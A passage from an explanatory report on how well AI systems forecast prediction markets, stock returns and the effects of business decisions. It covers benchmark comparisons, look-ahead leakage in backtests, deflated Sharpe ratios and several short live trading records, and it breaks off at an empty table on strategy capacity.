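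The Financial Times ran a test of this kind on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the newspaper compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on past meetings from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep out later information. The AI system did about as well as the market because, as its explanations show, it drew on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting it relied heavily on market-based trackers, and before the September 2025 meeting it listed Polymarket and a tool based on futures prices among its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

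A forecast built this way is of little use for betting on the same market, because when the price is wrong, the forecast will tend to be wrong in the same way. This is not a problem for a company that only wants to know whether interest rates will fall.

Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's rate decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, but one outcome is little evidence that 100% was a better forecast than 92%. The Federal Reserve makes about eight rate decisions a year, so the whole test can have covered only about 14.

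### Three models ahead of the price

Against this mostly negative record, Gu and colleagues report in July 2026 that three general-purpose models beat market prices. They used 94,453 archived forecasts from 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. Each forecast came with the market price at the time and the eventual outcome. The paper's main table covers five selected entries, shown here with the two from ForecastBench (a positive figure means more accurate than the price):

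| Forecaster | Questions | Advantage over the price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | ForecastBench | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 |
| Superforecaster median | ForecastBench | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | Kalshi and Polymarket | 0.0076 | 0.0014 to 0.0136 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Kalshi and Polymarket | 0.0039 | 0.0008 to 0.0073 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Kalshi and Polymarket | 0.0033 | 0.0003 to 0.0067 |
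| GPT-5.5, prompt C | Kalshi and Polymarket | −0.0056 | −0.0101 to −0.0012 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | Kalshi and Polymarket | −0.0059 | −0.0129 to 0.0009 |

The advantages on Kalshi and Polymarket may be even smaller than they look. If the paper's table uses Brier's original two-outcome formula, as the paper's general definition suggests, its figures are twice as large as they would be on ForecastBench's scale.

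Part of the disagreement with Dominus comes from the statistics. The intervals for the three successful models exclude zero, but they aren't adjusted for the paper's having tested 18 models. They imply p-values of roughly 0.015, 0.02 and 0.04. With 18 tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the top three ranks are about 0.003, 0.006 and 0.008, so none of the three models would pass, even if the p-values were halved to test only for an advantage. Still, luck would usually produce at most one apparent winner among 18 models with no edge, so the three results are suggestive, though weaker evidence than the individual intervals make them look.

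ForecastBench is also less able to detect small advantages than the test by Gu and colleagues. The margin of error for Cassi's score is about 0.017 either way, five times GPT-5.6 Sol's entire advantage. With a margin that wide, ForecastBench would almost certainly miss a real edge of 0.003. Gu and colleagues had about 900 to 1,100 events for each of the three models, and their margins are between 0.003 and 0.006. So the absence of confirmed winners on ForecastBench doesn't rule out advantages of the size they found.

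Newer models probably also explain some of the difference. ForecastBench's entries go back to 2024, when models were much weaker. In Gu and colleagues' results, the older DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 trailed the price by 0.140 and 0.115, while the more recent Gemini 3 was level with it. But newer models don't always match the price, since both versions of GPT-5.5 trailed it. Gemini 3 also stayed within 15 points of the price in 94% of its forecasts, which by itself prevents most large errors.

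Finally, the models in the Kalshi and Polymarket data were compared with the market price at the time of their forecast, whereas ForecastBench's entrants were compared with a price ten days newer than the one in their prompts. Half of ForecastBench's market questions also had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little to gain. The other platforms' mix of sports, politics, economics and cryptocurrency may offer more chances to find a wrong price, but neither study tested this directly. One of the paper's authors also works for Kalshi's research arm, and an exchange benefits when people believe they can win on it.

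The best models are now plausibly slightly more accurate than the market price, but nobody has firmly established this for a named system. Even the largest of the three leads, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.0076, is smaller than the expected penalty for a single 10-point error.

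## Whether accuracy on test questions carries over to investment decisions

Most questions in ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments settle within weeks or months, and the answers rarely depend on what the reader of the forecast does. Large investments usually raise other kinds of question. For example, a supermarket chain might be thinking of buying a smaller rival. "Will the rival's sales grow next year?" is an ordinary test question. "If interest rates fall, will the rival's sales grow?" is conditional, because the forecast can be scored only if rates fall. "Will buying the rival make its sales grow?" is causal, because it compares a future with the purchase to a future without it, and only one of them will happen. "Will the purchase have paid for itself by 2036?" is also causal, and nobody can score it for ten years.

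### When the condition and the outcome share a cause

In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which reports this from conversations with people at the institute, gives no figures but describes the problem as an odd misunderstanding of the concept. The experts expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI systems were worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and they would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute expected better measurements within a few months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

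Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a buyer. Suppose the supermarket chain is more likely to go through with the purchase in a strong regional economy, because banks lend more readily, and that the rival's sales also depend on the economy:

| Economy | Chance of this economy | Chance the purchase goes ahead | Chance that sales grow, with or without the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 80% | 70% |
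| Weak | 50% | 20% | 30% |

In this example, the purchase has no effect on sales. But if it goes ahead, there is an 80% chance that the economy is strong, so the chance of sales growth is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If it falls through, the chance of sales growth is 38%. Both forecasts are correct, but a board that subtracts one from the other will attribute the 24-point difference to the purchase when it comes from the economy.

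A consistency check would not reveal the mistake, because it can't show whether a cause has been confused with a coincidence. The purchase has a 50% chance of going ahead, and the average of 62% and 38% is 50%, which matches the overall chance of growth. Consistency checks are still useful, partly because they don't require waiting for the outcome. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies them to forecasts of stock returns several years ahead.

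Comparing futures with the same economy fixes this. With or without the purchase, the chance of growth is 70% in a strong economy and 30% in a weak one, so the apparent effect disappears. The experts Alexander spoke to suggested building causal forecasts this way, from many conditional ones. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the list of factors omits an important shared cause. It can also fail if the list includes something the purchase itself changes. For example, if the purchase would drive away the rival's best managers, comparing only futures in which they stay hides part of the damage.

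FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, makes the same distinction. It recommends conditional forecasts for events outside the customer's control, and a separate tool that forecasts the outcome of each option for choices such as how much to fund a project. Because an acquisition is a choice, a buyer should use the second tool, but its forecasts can still be wrong.

Past decisions are a poor test of a forecasting system, because its forecasts influence which outcomes the company sees. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically. If the system forecasts that a purchase will fail, the board doesn't buy, and nobody learns whether the purchase would have worked. After twenty decisions, the company can score only the purchases that the system favoured, so a system that rejects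 good deals could still show no errors.

### Measuring effects in a strategy game

A computer game avoids this problem because researchers can save it, change one thing and play on from the same point. The institute uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several civilisations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. For causal questions, they copied the saved game and either gave one civilisation 500 gold or changed its government to a republic.

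When told about the change, all nine models in the main comparison made better forecasts of the altered game, with average gains of 0.013 to 0.062. But in a control run, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with a meaningless one and 0.360 with the change to a republic. The researchers conclude that the model was reacting to the change itself and not just to the word "if". They may be right, but 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. They describe these runs as demonstrations and have not yet released the part of the benchmark that covers ordinary conditional questions.

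A larger test followed in October. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used 475 Freeciv worlds, eleven models and eleven kinds of change, such as altering a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to others. Ten of the models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. To score the size of the effects, the researchers used a measure called capture:

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects)

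A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. With a full view of the game, all eleven models scored below zero. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60. Random differences between replays limit the best possible score to about 0.39, but they can't explain a negative score. The models overreacted, shifting their forecasts as much for placebo changes, which should have made little difference, as for real ones.

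A forecast can get the direction of an effect right and still cost an investor money if it gets the size wrong. Suppose buying a rival would raise annual profit by $4 million and a model predicts $10 million. The error is $6 million, so the capture is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. A forecast of no effect would have been closer, with an error of $4 million. A board that based its bid on the $10 million could badly overpay.

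GPT-5.6 Sol's capture rose sharply, to 0.13, when the researchers gave it tools and a manual with the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. A company might get a similar benefit from supplying detailed records of its past acquisitions, if it has enough of them.

*CivWorldBench* also has evidence that forecasting skill carries over. The models' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores on three real-world forecasting leaderboards (0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation), although each comparison included only four to six models. A buyer could reasonably use this evidence to choose between two systems, but it doesn't show that the better one is good enough. Models that made better ordinary forecasts also didn't always give better advice. Kimi K3 made better ordinary forecasts of the game than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. But when each model advised an agent playing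 the game, the agent's average result was 0.66 points worse with Kimi K3's advice than when it reviewed its own plan. Its average result was 1.40 points better with Sol's advice and 1.28 points better with Opus's.

Real markets are harder to forecast than Freeciv because the game has fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents. Alexander argues that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions could still be similar in both. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

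### Questions that take years to settle

Long-range forecasters get little practice because they must wait years to see whether each forecast was right. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) adds that short-range practice may teach the wrong habits. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for forecasting the next month but may not be for the next decade.

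In the game used by *ForecastBench-Sim*, the nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. A model's rank on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions also became less predictive of its rank in the game. The correlation between the two ranks was 0.63 at 30 turns, 0.17 at 150 and 0.48 at 210.

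More capable models do worse on some long-range questions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about 30 models five years of house prices for 19 US metropolitan areas, ending in December 2005, without telling them what the numbers represented. They asked each model for a range of outcomes up to three years ahead, by which time the housing bubble had burst. Models with higher scores on general ability tests tended to give worse ranges (a correlation of −0.67). A possible reason comes from experiments with artificial data, in which the stronger models detected accelerating growth more reliably and raised the top of their range to match, so they were further off when the growth stopped. When growth was steady, the stronger models did better, even if a crash followed.

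In the same researchers' Freeciv data, the stronger models did better when forecasts were scored against a single threshold but worse when they were scored over the whole range of outcomes. A yes/no track record would not have revealed this weakness. Someone valuing a fast-growing software company needs a forecast of the whole range, because the price depends on how much the company will earn and not just on whether it will grow.

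Telling the models that the numbers were house prices removed the pattern, but similar information did not help with hyperinflation. On one Brazilian series, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then gave a central forecast about seven million times too high. The researchers chose the housing and inflation cases because they knew the trend had broken, so these cases are a poor guide to how often such failures occur. But they also found a weaker version of the pattern in 1,339 measles seasons that they had not selected for a break. They limited the models' reasoning on the real-world data, and a full forecasting system with search might do better.

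Forecasting milestones can give earlier feedback. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees*, eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers to nearer-term questions would change their forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Questions developed through structured expert interviews and due to settle in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The supermarket chain could forecast whether the rival's managers will still be there after a year and estimate how much the answer would change the ten-year forecast. This would test part of the forecast early, but not the assumed link between the managers and the final profit.

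### Forecasts of AI progress

Good general forecasters have repeatedly been wrong about AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow. This one case proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

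Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, offers broader evidence by scoring forecasts against 18 months of progress:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
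| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts of the two test scores were higher than most but still too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, even though investors have good reason to discount forecasts from people with shares to sell.

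The misses are correlated, because progress sped up after 2024 and someone who expected it to slow again would have been wrong on most rows of the table. Todd also chose which forecasts to score. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Some experts told Alexander that they see no special problem with AI forecasts. Still, someone who used superforecasters' estimates to value an AI company in 2025 would probably have undervalued it.

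Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new. These forecasts didn't follow the recent trend closely enough, while in the housing data the mistake was to follow it, so a simple rule about trends would have fixed one error and made the other worse.

Conversely, people who were good at forecasting AI have done worse on other subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews an older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that its technical forecasts mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. An investment in an AI company may depend on both kinds of forecast. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, also found that language models' accuracy varied sharply with the subject and wording of the question.

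### The case for using the forecasts anyway

Forecasters on any subject find evidence, look for comparable cases and weigh reasons on both sides, and these skills should carry over to investment decisions to some extent. De Neufville now thinks that AI agents reason through questions like a skilled human, partly because models have solved important open problems in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that intelligence may even help more with some long-range questions than with short-range ones. A sports result depends heavily on luck, but whether cheap AI labour will replace human workers or make them more productive may depend mostly on economics that a good enough thinker could work out.

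Human judgement, the alternative, has many of the same gaps. Superforecasters were also wrong about AI progress, and few managers have had their predictions about acquisitions scored. In a small pilot using the strategy game Freeciv, Lee and colleagues asked ten people to give ranges for 24 questions. The ten people's combined forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the options.

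This is a good reason to consult an AI system alongside the managers, or even to prefer it, but a weaker reason to bet heavily on its answer. If neither the system nor the managers can reliably predict the effect of a purchase, the company can bid less or not buy at all. Managers may also have information the system lacks, for example from meeting the people who run the rival.

The institute's new measurements could settle part of the disagreement if the same AI systems and people answer ordinary, conditional and causal questions on matched subjects. If both groups lose about the same amount of accuracy on the conditional and causal questions, a system that is as accurate as experts on ordinary questions should also be about as accurate as they are on an acquisition. If the AI systems lose more, their benchmark scores overstate their value to an investor.

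Companies can test causal forecasts on a small scale. A supermarket chain that tries a new pricing scheme in randomly chosen stores can measure its effect by comparing those stores with the rest. If the chain asks the AI system and its managers for forecasts beforehand, it can see which came closer and whether either beat a forecast of no effect. Several dozen such trials would show whether the system exaggerates effects in that business as models do in Freeciv. They would provide less evidence about acquisitions, which no company can assign at random. For ten-year questions, forecasts recorded now that include full ranges and milestones after one and three years would provide some evidence by the end of 2029.

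## What backtests and live trading records prove

A backtest runs a forecasting system on past events, such as those of 2019, and adds up what its bets would have earned, so the developer doesn't have to wait until 2029 to score forecasts made now. Investors have long tested trading rules this way. A rule such as "buy every company that costs less than ten times last year's earnings" contains no information about what happened next, but a language model's training data often does. A live record avoids this problem because the system bets on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. But the live records of AI systems are still short, and most involve little or no real money.

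### Memory that looks like foresight

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The next day its shares rose as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the jump, and asked which way the share price had moved. The model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". If a backtest had shown it the headline about the loan, it could have answered "good news" from memory of the price jump and been marked correct without any skill at reading headlines.

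Look-ahead leakage occurs when a model tested on past events has access to their outcomes. Gao and colleagues measure it by making the model choose between "up", "down" and "unknown", then adding the probabilities it gives to "up" and "down". The model's training data ended in December 2023, its training cutoff. This recall score was clearly above zero for dates before the cutoff and close to zero for dates after it.

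They then tested whether recall was helping the forecasts. Before the cutoff, when the model rated a headline one step better (good instead of neutral, for example), the next day's return averaged 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect was 0.067 points stronger, or about a third, when the recall score was one standard deviation higher. In 2024, after the cutoff, recall made no significant difference. A buyer can run the same test on a system if the supplier gives access to the probabilities behind the model's answers.

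Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, looked at the effect on simulated profits. AI agents managed a portfolio of five large technology stocks over two six-month periods in which simply holding the stocks returned about 25%. The standard models could have read about the first period in training, but the second came after their cutoffs. The Pitinf models, which a company sells for backtesting, have a cutoff of January 2020, before both periods. The figures are percentage points above or below holding the same stocks:

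| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| Rule: buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 |
| Rule: buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 |

The rule of buying recent losers uses no memorized data, yet its result fell by 11 points, so a change in the market could account for much of the models' decline. The comparison between models is better evidence. All three standard models fell by 15 to 22 points, while none of the three Pitinf models fell. But five stocks and two periods are too few to establish how large the effect usually is.

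### Search results from the future

Even if the model has no memory of an event, its search tool can find the answer. Limiting searches to pages from before a certain date does not reliably prevent this. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains that publishers update old articles, and that the search engine's snippets and choice of results can also reflect later events. For example, a search for a company's managers in 2024 may list one vice-president first because she became chief executive in 2026.

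Leakage of this kind may have affected some well-known results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an early evaluation on 177 past Metaculus questions, where a model narrowly beat the human crowd with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The result was not repeated on other questions, and wrong dates in Google's index may have let the model see later articles. The same review notes that Bridgewater's tie with superforecasters also came from questions that had already settled. The researchers found leakage in 1.65% of search results.

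Even a small share of leaked results can affect many questions, because a system reads many results for each one. If it reads 40 and the leaks are spread evenly, about half the questions have at least one leak. In practice, leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many don't give away the answer. Still, Bridgewater's lead over the superforecasters was only 0.0034, and leaks that revealed the answers to about 3% of the questions would be enough to produce it. The company's small live test did not have this problem.

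When FutureSearch writes a question, its agents save 10,000 to 20,000 web pages on the subject, and later tests can search only those pages. This is much safer than a date filter but may not be perfect. According to FutureSearch, the search tool in its earlier benchmarks runs a live web search, removes every page that wasn't saved, and writes new extracts for the rest. Today's search ranking therefore still influences which saved pages an agent sees.

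FutureSearch's newest benchmark shows how many checks a single result can need. Its 2,386 questions date from late April and May 2026, and the best single model, Claude Opus 5, has a training cutoff of May 2026, so it could have memorised some answers. FutureSearch asked the model about five events from that month, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none right. FutureSearch also found that the model's lead was no larger on questions closer to the cutoff, that it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models, and that in its biggest wins it relied on sources published before the question date. These checks make memorisation unlikely, but they can't rule out that more recent training helped the model choose better searches.

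Asking a model for its own training cutoff is unreliable. FutureSearch asked three models with no published cutoff about events from successive months to find each one's cutoff. When asked for the date directly, two of the models gave dates that were months off, and the third never gave one.

### Models that stop at a date

The cleanest remedy is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models for *DATEDGPT*, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, since a page collected in 2015 may have been written earlier but not later.

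A model can also pick up later knowledge when developers train it to follow instructions, because newer models often write the practice answers. Yan and colleagues let a newer model write them, but a script rejected any answer that used words outside a document from the right year and a fixed list of connecting words. As a final check, they measured how well a model predicted news headlines from each quarter, and its predictions got steadily worse after its cutoff.

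The team then asked the models whether each of 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. A simulated portfolio bought the stocks with good news, bet against those with bad news, and held each position for a day. In the clean version, a model trained only up to the previous year rated each headline. In the leaky version, the 2024 model rated all of them:

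| Version | Average daily return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.73% | 3.20 |
| Leaky | 1.02% | 3.65 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, usually per year. A fund that beats the risk-free rate by 10% a year with a volatility of 20% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Both figures in the table are extremely high by comparison.

To isolate the leakage, Yan and colleagues subtracted the clean model's ratings from the leaky model's. When this difference was one standard deviation larger, the next day's return was 0.264 percentage points higher, far more than chance would explain. Leakage may not account for the whole increase, because the 2024 model also scores slightly better than the older ones on general language tests.

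The clean portfolio shows that headlines contained useful information, but nobody could have earned its full returns, because the figures leave out trading costs and the portfolio changes every day. If each purchase or sale cost 0.1%, buying and selling both halves of the portfolio would cost 0.4% a day. That would take more than half the average daily return and lower the Sharpe ratio to about 1.4.

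These models are also tiny by current standards, with 1.3 billion parameters, so a clean backtest of one reveals little about the much stronger model an investor would use. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, argue that training a leading model for each past date would probably cost too much, and that there may not be enough old text. They instead steer a large model with two small ones, one trained on the text the large model should forget and the other on the text it should keep. When the first small model assigns a word a much higher probability than the second does, the large model becomes less likely to use that word.

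*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses a prompt to bring out a single model's memories, then subtracts their influence from its answers. With five large stocks over 2010–2020, this correction cut one model's average simulated return by 67%. It barely changed the three larger models' results for 2025, which came after their training cutoffs. Such corrections can show that a backtest was inflated, but not that the remaining profit is free of leakage.

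Li and colleagues describe the choice of test period as a trap, because long backtests are contaminated and the clean period since a model's cutoff is too short to prove much. FutureSearch says the models it would use generally have cutoffs less than a year old.

### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Luck can produce a good Sharpe ratio, especially over a short period. The standard error, the typical gap between the measured ratio and the true one, is about 1 after one year and 0.5 after four. In general it is 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. Dividing the measured ratio by this error gives the t-statistic, which shows how far a result is from what a worthless strategy would be expected to earn:

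t = Sharpe ratio × √years

A worthless strategy has about a 2% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. The formula is an approximation that works best when daily returns are independent of each other and extreme returns are rare. For the clean backtest by Yan and colleagues, a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 over eleven years gives a t-statistic of 10.6, close to the 10.1 they calculate after adjusting for common risk factors.

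This threshold assumes a single attempt. If a developer tests 100 unrelated, worthless strategies on one year of data, there is a 90% chance that at least one will have a Sharpe ratio above 2, and the best will average about 2.5. Developers can easily reach 100 attempts without noticing, because three models, four prompts, three lists of stocks and three holding periods make 108 versions. Someone who sees only the best version can't tell whether it is a real discovery or luck.

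In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction called the deflated Sharpe ratio. It first works out a hurdle, the Sharpe ratio to expect from the best of all the attempts if every one were worthless. It then asks how far the reported ratio is above the hurdle. In simplified form:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((measured Sharpe ratio − hurdle) ÷ standard error)

Φ is the function that turns a distance in standard errors into a probability under the bell curve. Despite its name, the result is therefore a number between 0% and 100%, and 95% is a common pass mark. The same Sharpe ratio of 2.5 can pass or fail:

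| Length of backtest | Attempts | Hurdle | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 1 year | 100 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 5 years | 100 | 1.1 | 99.9% |

The full version bases the hurdle on how much results varied across attempts, and it is harder to pass for strategies with rare, large losses. Near-copies of one strategy count as fewer attempts than unrelated strategies do. The hurdle rises slowly, to about 3.2 for 1,000 attempts over one year, but a language model can write and test that many trading rules cheaply. Only the developer knows how many attempts were made, so a buyer has to ask. The correction also doesn't account for leakage, since a model that has memorized the outcomes can pass with a single attempt.

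### Four live records

On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch forecast the revenue, profit margins and shareholder payouts of every company in the S&P 500. It used the forecasts to build a paper portfolio, with no real money, that bought the stocks that looked most undervalued and bet an equal amount against those that looked most overvalued, balanced across industries. By May 2026 the portfolio had returned 26.6%, against 16.9% for the S&P 500, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* puts the alpha, the return that general market movements don't explain, at 21% a year and reports that the research cost at least $10,000.

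Alpha and the Sharpe ratio are more informative here than the comparison with the index, because a portfolio with equal bets for and against stocks is not meant to rise with the market. FutureSearch gives the date of the forecasts but does not say when it chose the rules for turning them into a portfolio. If it compared several sets of rules afterwards, each set counts as an attempt.

For *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a language model rate about 1,000 large US companies every trading day, starting in April 2025. The model searched the live web and gave each stock a score from −5 to 5. They then calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-rated stocks at the next morning's opening price and selling them a day later. Over nine months, this strategy would have returned about 50%, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, while the Russell 1000 index of the same companies returned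 26%. They collected every rating before the market opened, so the model could not have known the outcome, but no money was invested.

Gu and colleagues traded on Kalshi with $200 of real money for 26 days in April and May 2026. Google's Gemini 3 checked the markets every two hours, and a rule turned its forecasts into orders, betting more when forecast and price were further apart. The account grew to $360.67. One trade was on whether the US president would sign an executive order between 19 and 25 April. The market price implied a 66% chance. Gemini 3 lowered its forecast to 31% because a widely reported order dated from 18 April, a day too early to count. The system bought 35 contracts against the event at 37 cents each, and by 27 April they were priced at 99 cents.

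Preseen has the most spectacular record, reportedly turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Astral Codex Ten post about it relies on the founder's word and includes no account statement or list of trades. The post later describes the gain as 100,000-fold, but going from $35 to $2 million is a gain of about 57,000-fold.

### What a few months can prove

Applying the formula to the three records with a Sharpe ratio gives:

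| Record | Length | Money at risk | Sharpe ratio | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 9 months | none | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Chen and Pu | 9 months | none | 2.43 | 2.1 |
| Gu and colleagues | 26 days | $200 | 3.35 | 0.9 |

FutureSearch's t-statistic of 2.7 would be good evidence of skill if this were the only portfolio of its kind. A single portfolio picked without skill would do this well less than 1% of the time. But if 100 groups had each started such a portfolio that August, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one matched it. Nobody knows how many AI portfolios there were, or how many owners stopped mentioning theirs after disappointing results.

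Chen and Pu's Sharpe ratio partly reflects a rising market, since their portfolio only bought stocks and the index gained 26%. Their daily alpha of 0.184% (t-statistic 2.46) is a better measure because it adjusts for the market and other common risk factors. But it applies only to the top-ranked stocks, and they also examined other groups of stocks and longer holding periods.

The Kalshi pilot was too short for its Sharpe ratio to mean much. Gu and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.90 to 6.12, which seems to rule out zero, but the standard formula gives about −2.8 to 9.5. Most of the profit also came from a few trades. Without the three best and three worst, the return drops from 80% to 24%. The researchers say that they were testing whether the method could survive real trading conditions, and that they could not establish a reliable edge.

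A moderate edge takes far longer to confirm. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which many investors would be happy with, needs 16 years before its expected t-statistic reaches 2. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs four years, and one with a ratio of 3 needs a little over five months. Short records can therefore confirm only very large edges, which are rare in competitive markets. An AI system also won't stay the same for 16 years. FutureSearch has already stopped actively updating the tool behind its portfolio, and a record made with one model is weaker evidence about its replacement.

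A buyer can allow for the rarity of large edges by shrinking the measured figure. If the true Sharpe ratios of such portfolios are spread around zero with a standard deviation of s, the best estimate for one of them is:

estimate = measured Sharpe ratio × s² ÷ (s² + 1/years)

FutureSearch's 3.1 falls to about 0.5 if s is 0.5, and to about 1.3 if s is 1. Nobody knows the right value of s, but either way, anyone who expects the next nine months to look like the last nine will probably be disappointed.

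Preseen reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. A bettor without an edge who pays fair prices ends up, on average, with the money they started with. A 1-in-57,000 chance of $2 million is worth $35, so that is the highest chance such a bettor could have of reaching $2 million from $35, however they arranged the bets. Even if 1,000 people had tried, the chance that any of them succeeded by luck would be below 2%. If the account is accurate and nobody added money along the way, Preseen very probably had an edge in those months. The main doubt is whether those conditions hold, which only the trading records could settle.

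### Missing failures and missing costs

Scott Alexander met the founders behind the Preseen and FutureSearch records at a prediction-market conference, where people whose systems had lost money had less reason to mention them. This is survivorship bias, in which successes look typical because the failures go unseen. A public leaderboard that keeps every entrant's result is less prone to it, and on the one that Gu and colleagues cite, every AI agent lost money.

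Secondhand accounts can also exaggerate returns. Alexander reports that one founder, apparently FutureSearch's, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The company's own figures for May show a lead of about 10 points, and 25% is closer to the portfolio's total return. Someone may have confused the two in retelling, or gains after May may explain the difference.

Survivorship affects backtests too. If a developer tests a strategy on the companies in an index today, the test leaves out those that dropped out because they went bankrupt or shrank, so almost any rule for buying stocks will look better than it was. Benhenda's five stocks, which include Apple and Nvidia, were all famous successes by the time of the study, although comparing each strategy with holding the same five removes part of that advantage. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of AI trading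 systems and found that only 48 reported controlling for survivorship, 50 reported testing on data from after the period used to build the system, and 47 reported explicit trading costs.

Fees and unfilled orders can determine whether a strategy works. In the Kalshi pilot, fees came to 13% of the starting capital ($26.31) in less than a month, and only 236 of the system's 396 orders were filled. A backtest that assumes every order is filled can miss this effect. It can also miss a pattern in which orders fail. An order to buy at 37 cents is more likely to go unfilled when the price is already rising, which is when the bet would have been most profitable.

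Chen and Pu estimate that trading costs would take less than 10% of their portfolio's alpha, because the shares of large companies are cheap to trade. A small investor would therefore probably still earn some alpha after costs.

### Why $2 million did not become $100 billion

Another seven months of the same returns would have turned Preseen's $2 million into more than $100 billion. When Alexander asked whether that would happen, the founder said no, because Kalshi had a limited amount of easy money, the system had already taken it, and people with similar systems had begun to compete for what was left.

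The amount of money that a strategy can use before its own trades remove the profit is its capacity. Take the earlier contract with a market price of 40 cents and a true probability of 50%. The price of 40 cents applies only to the contracts that somebody is offering at that price. A larger order has to go on to more expensive offers, for example:

| Contracts on offer | Price | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
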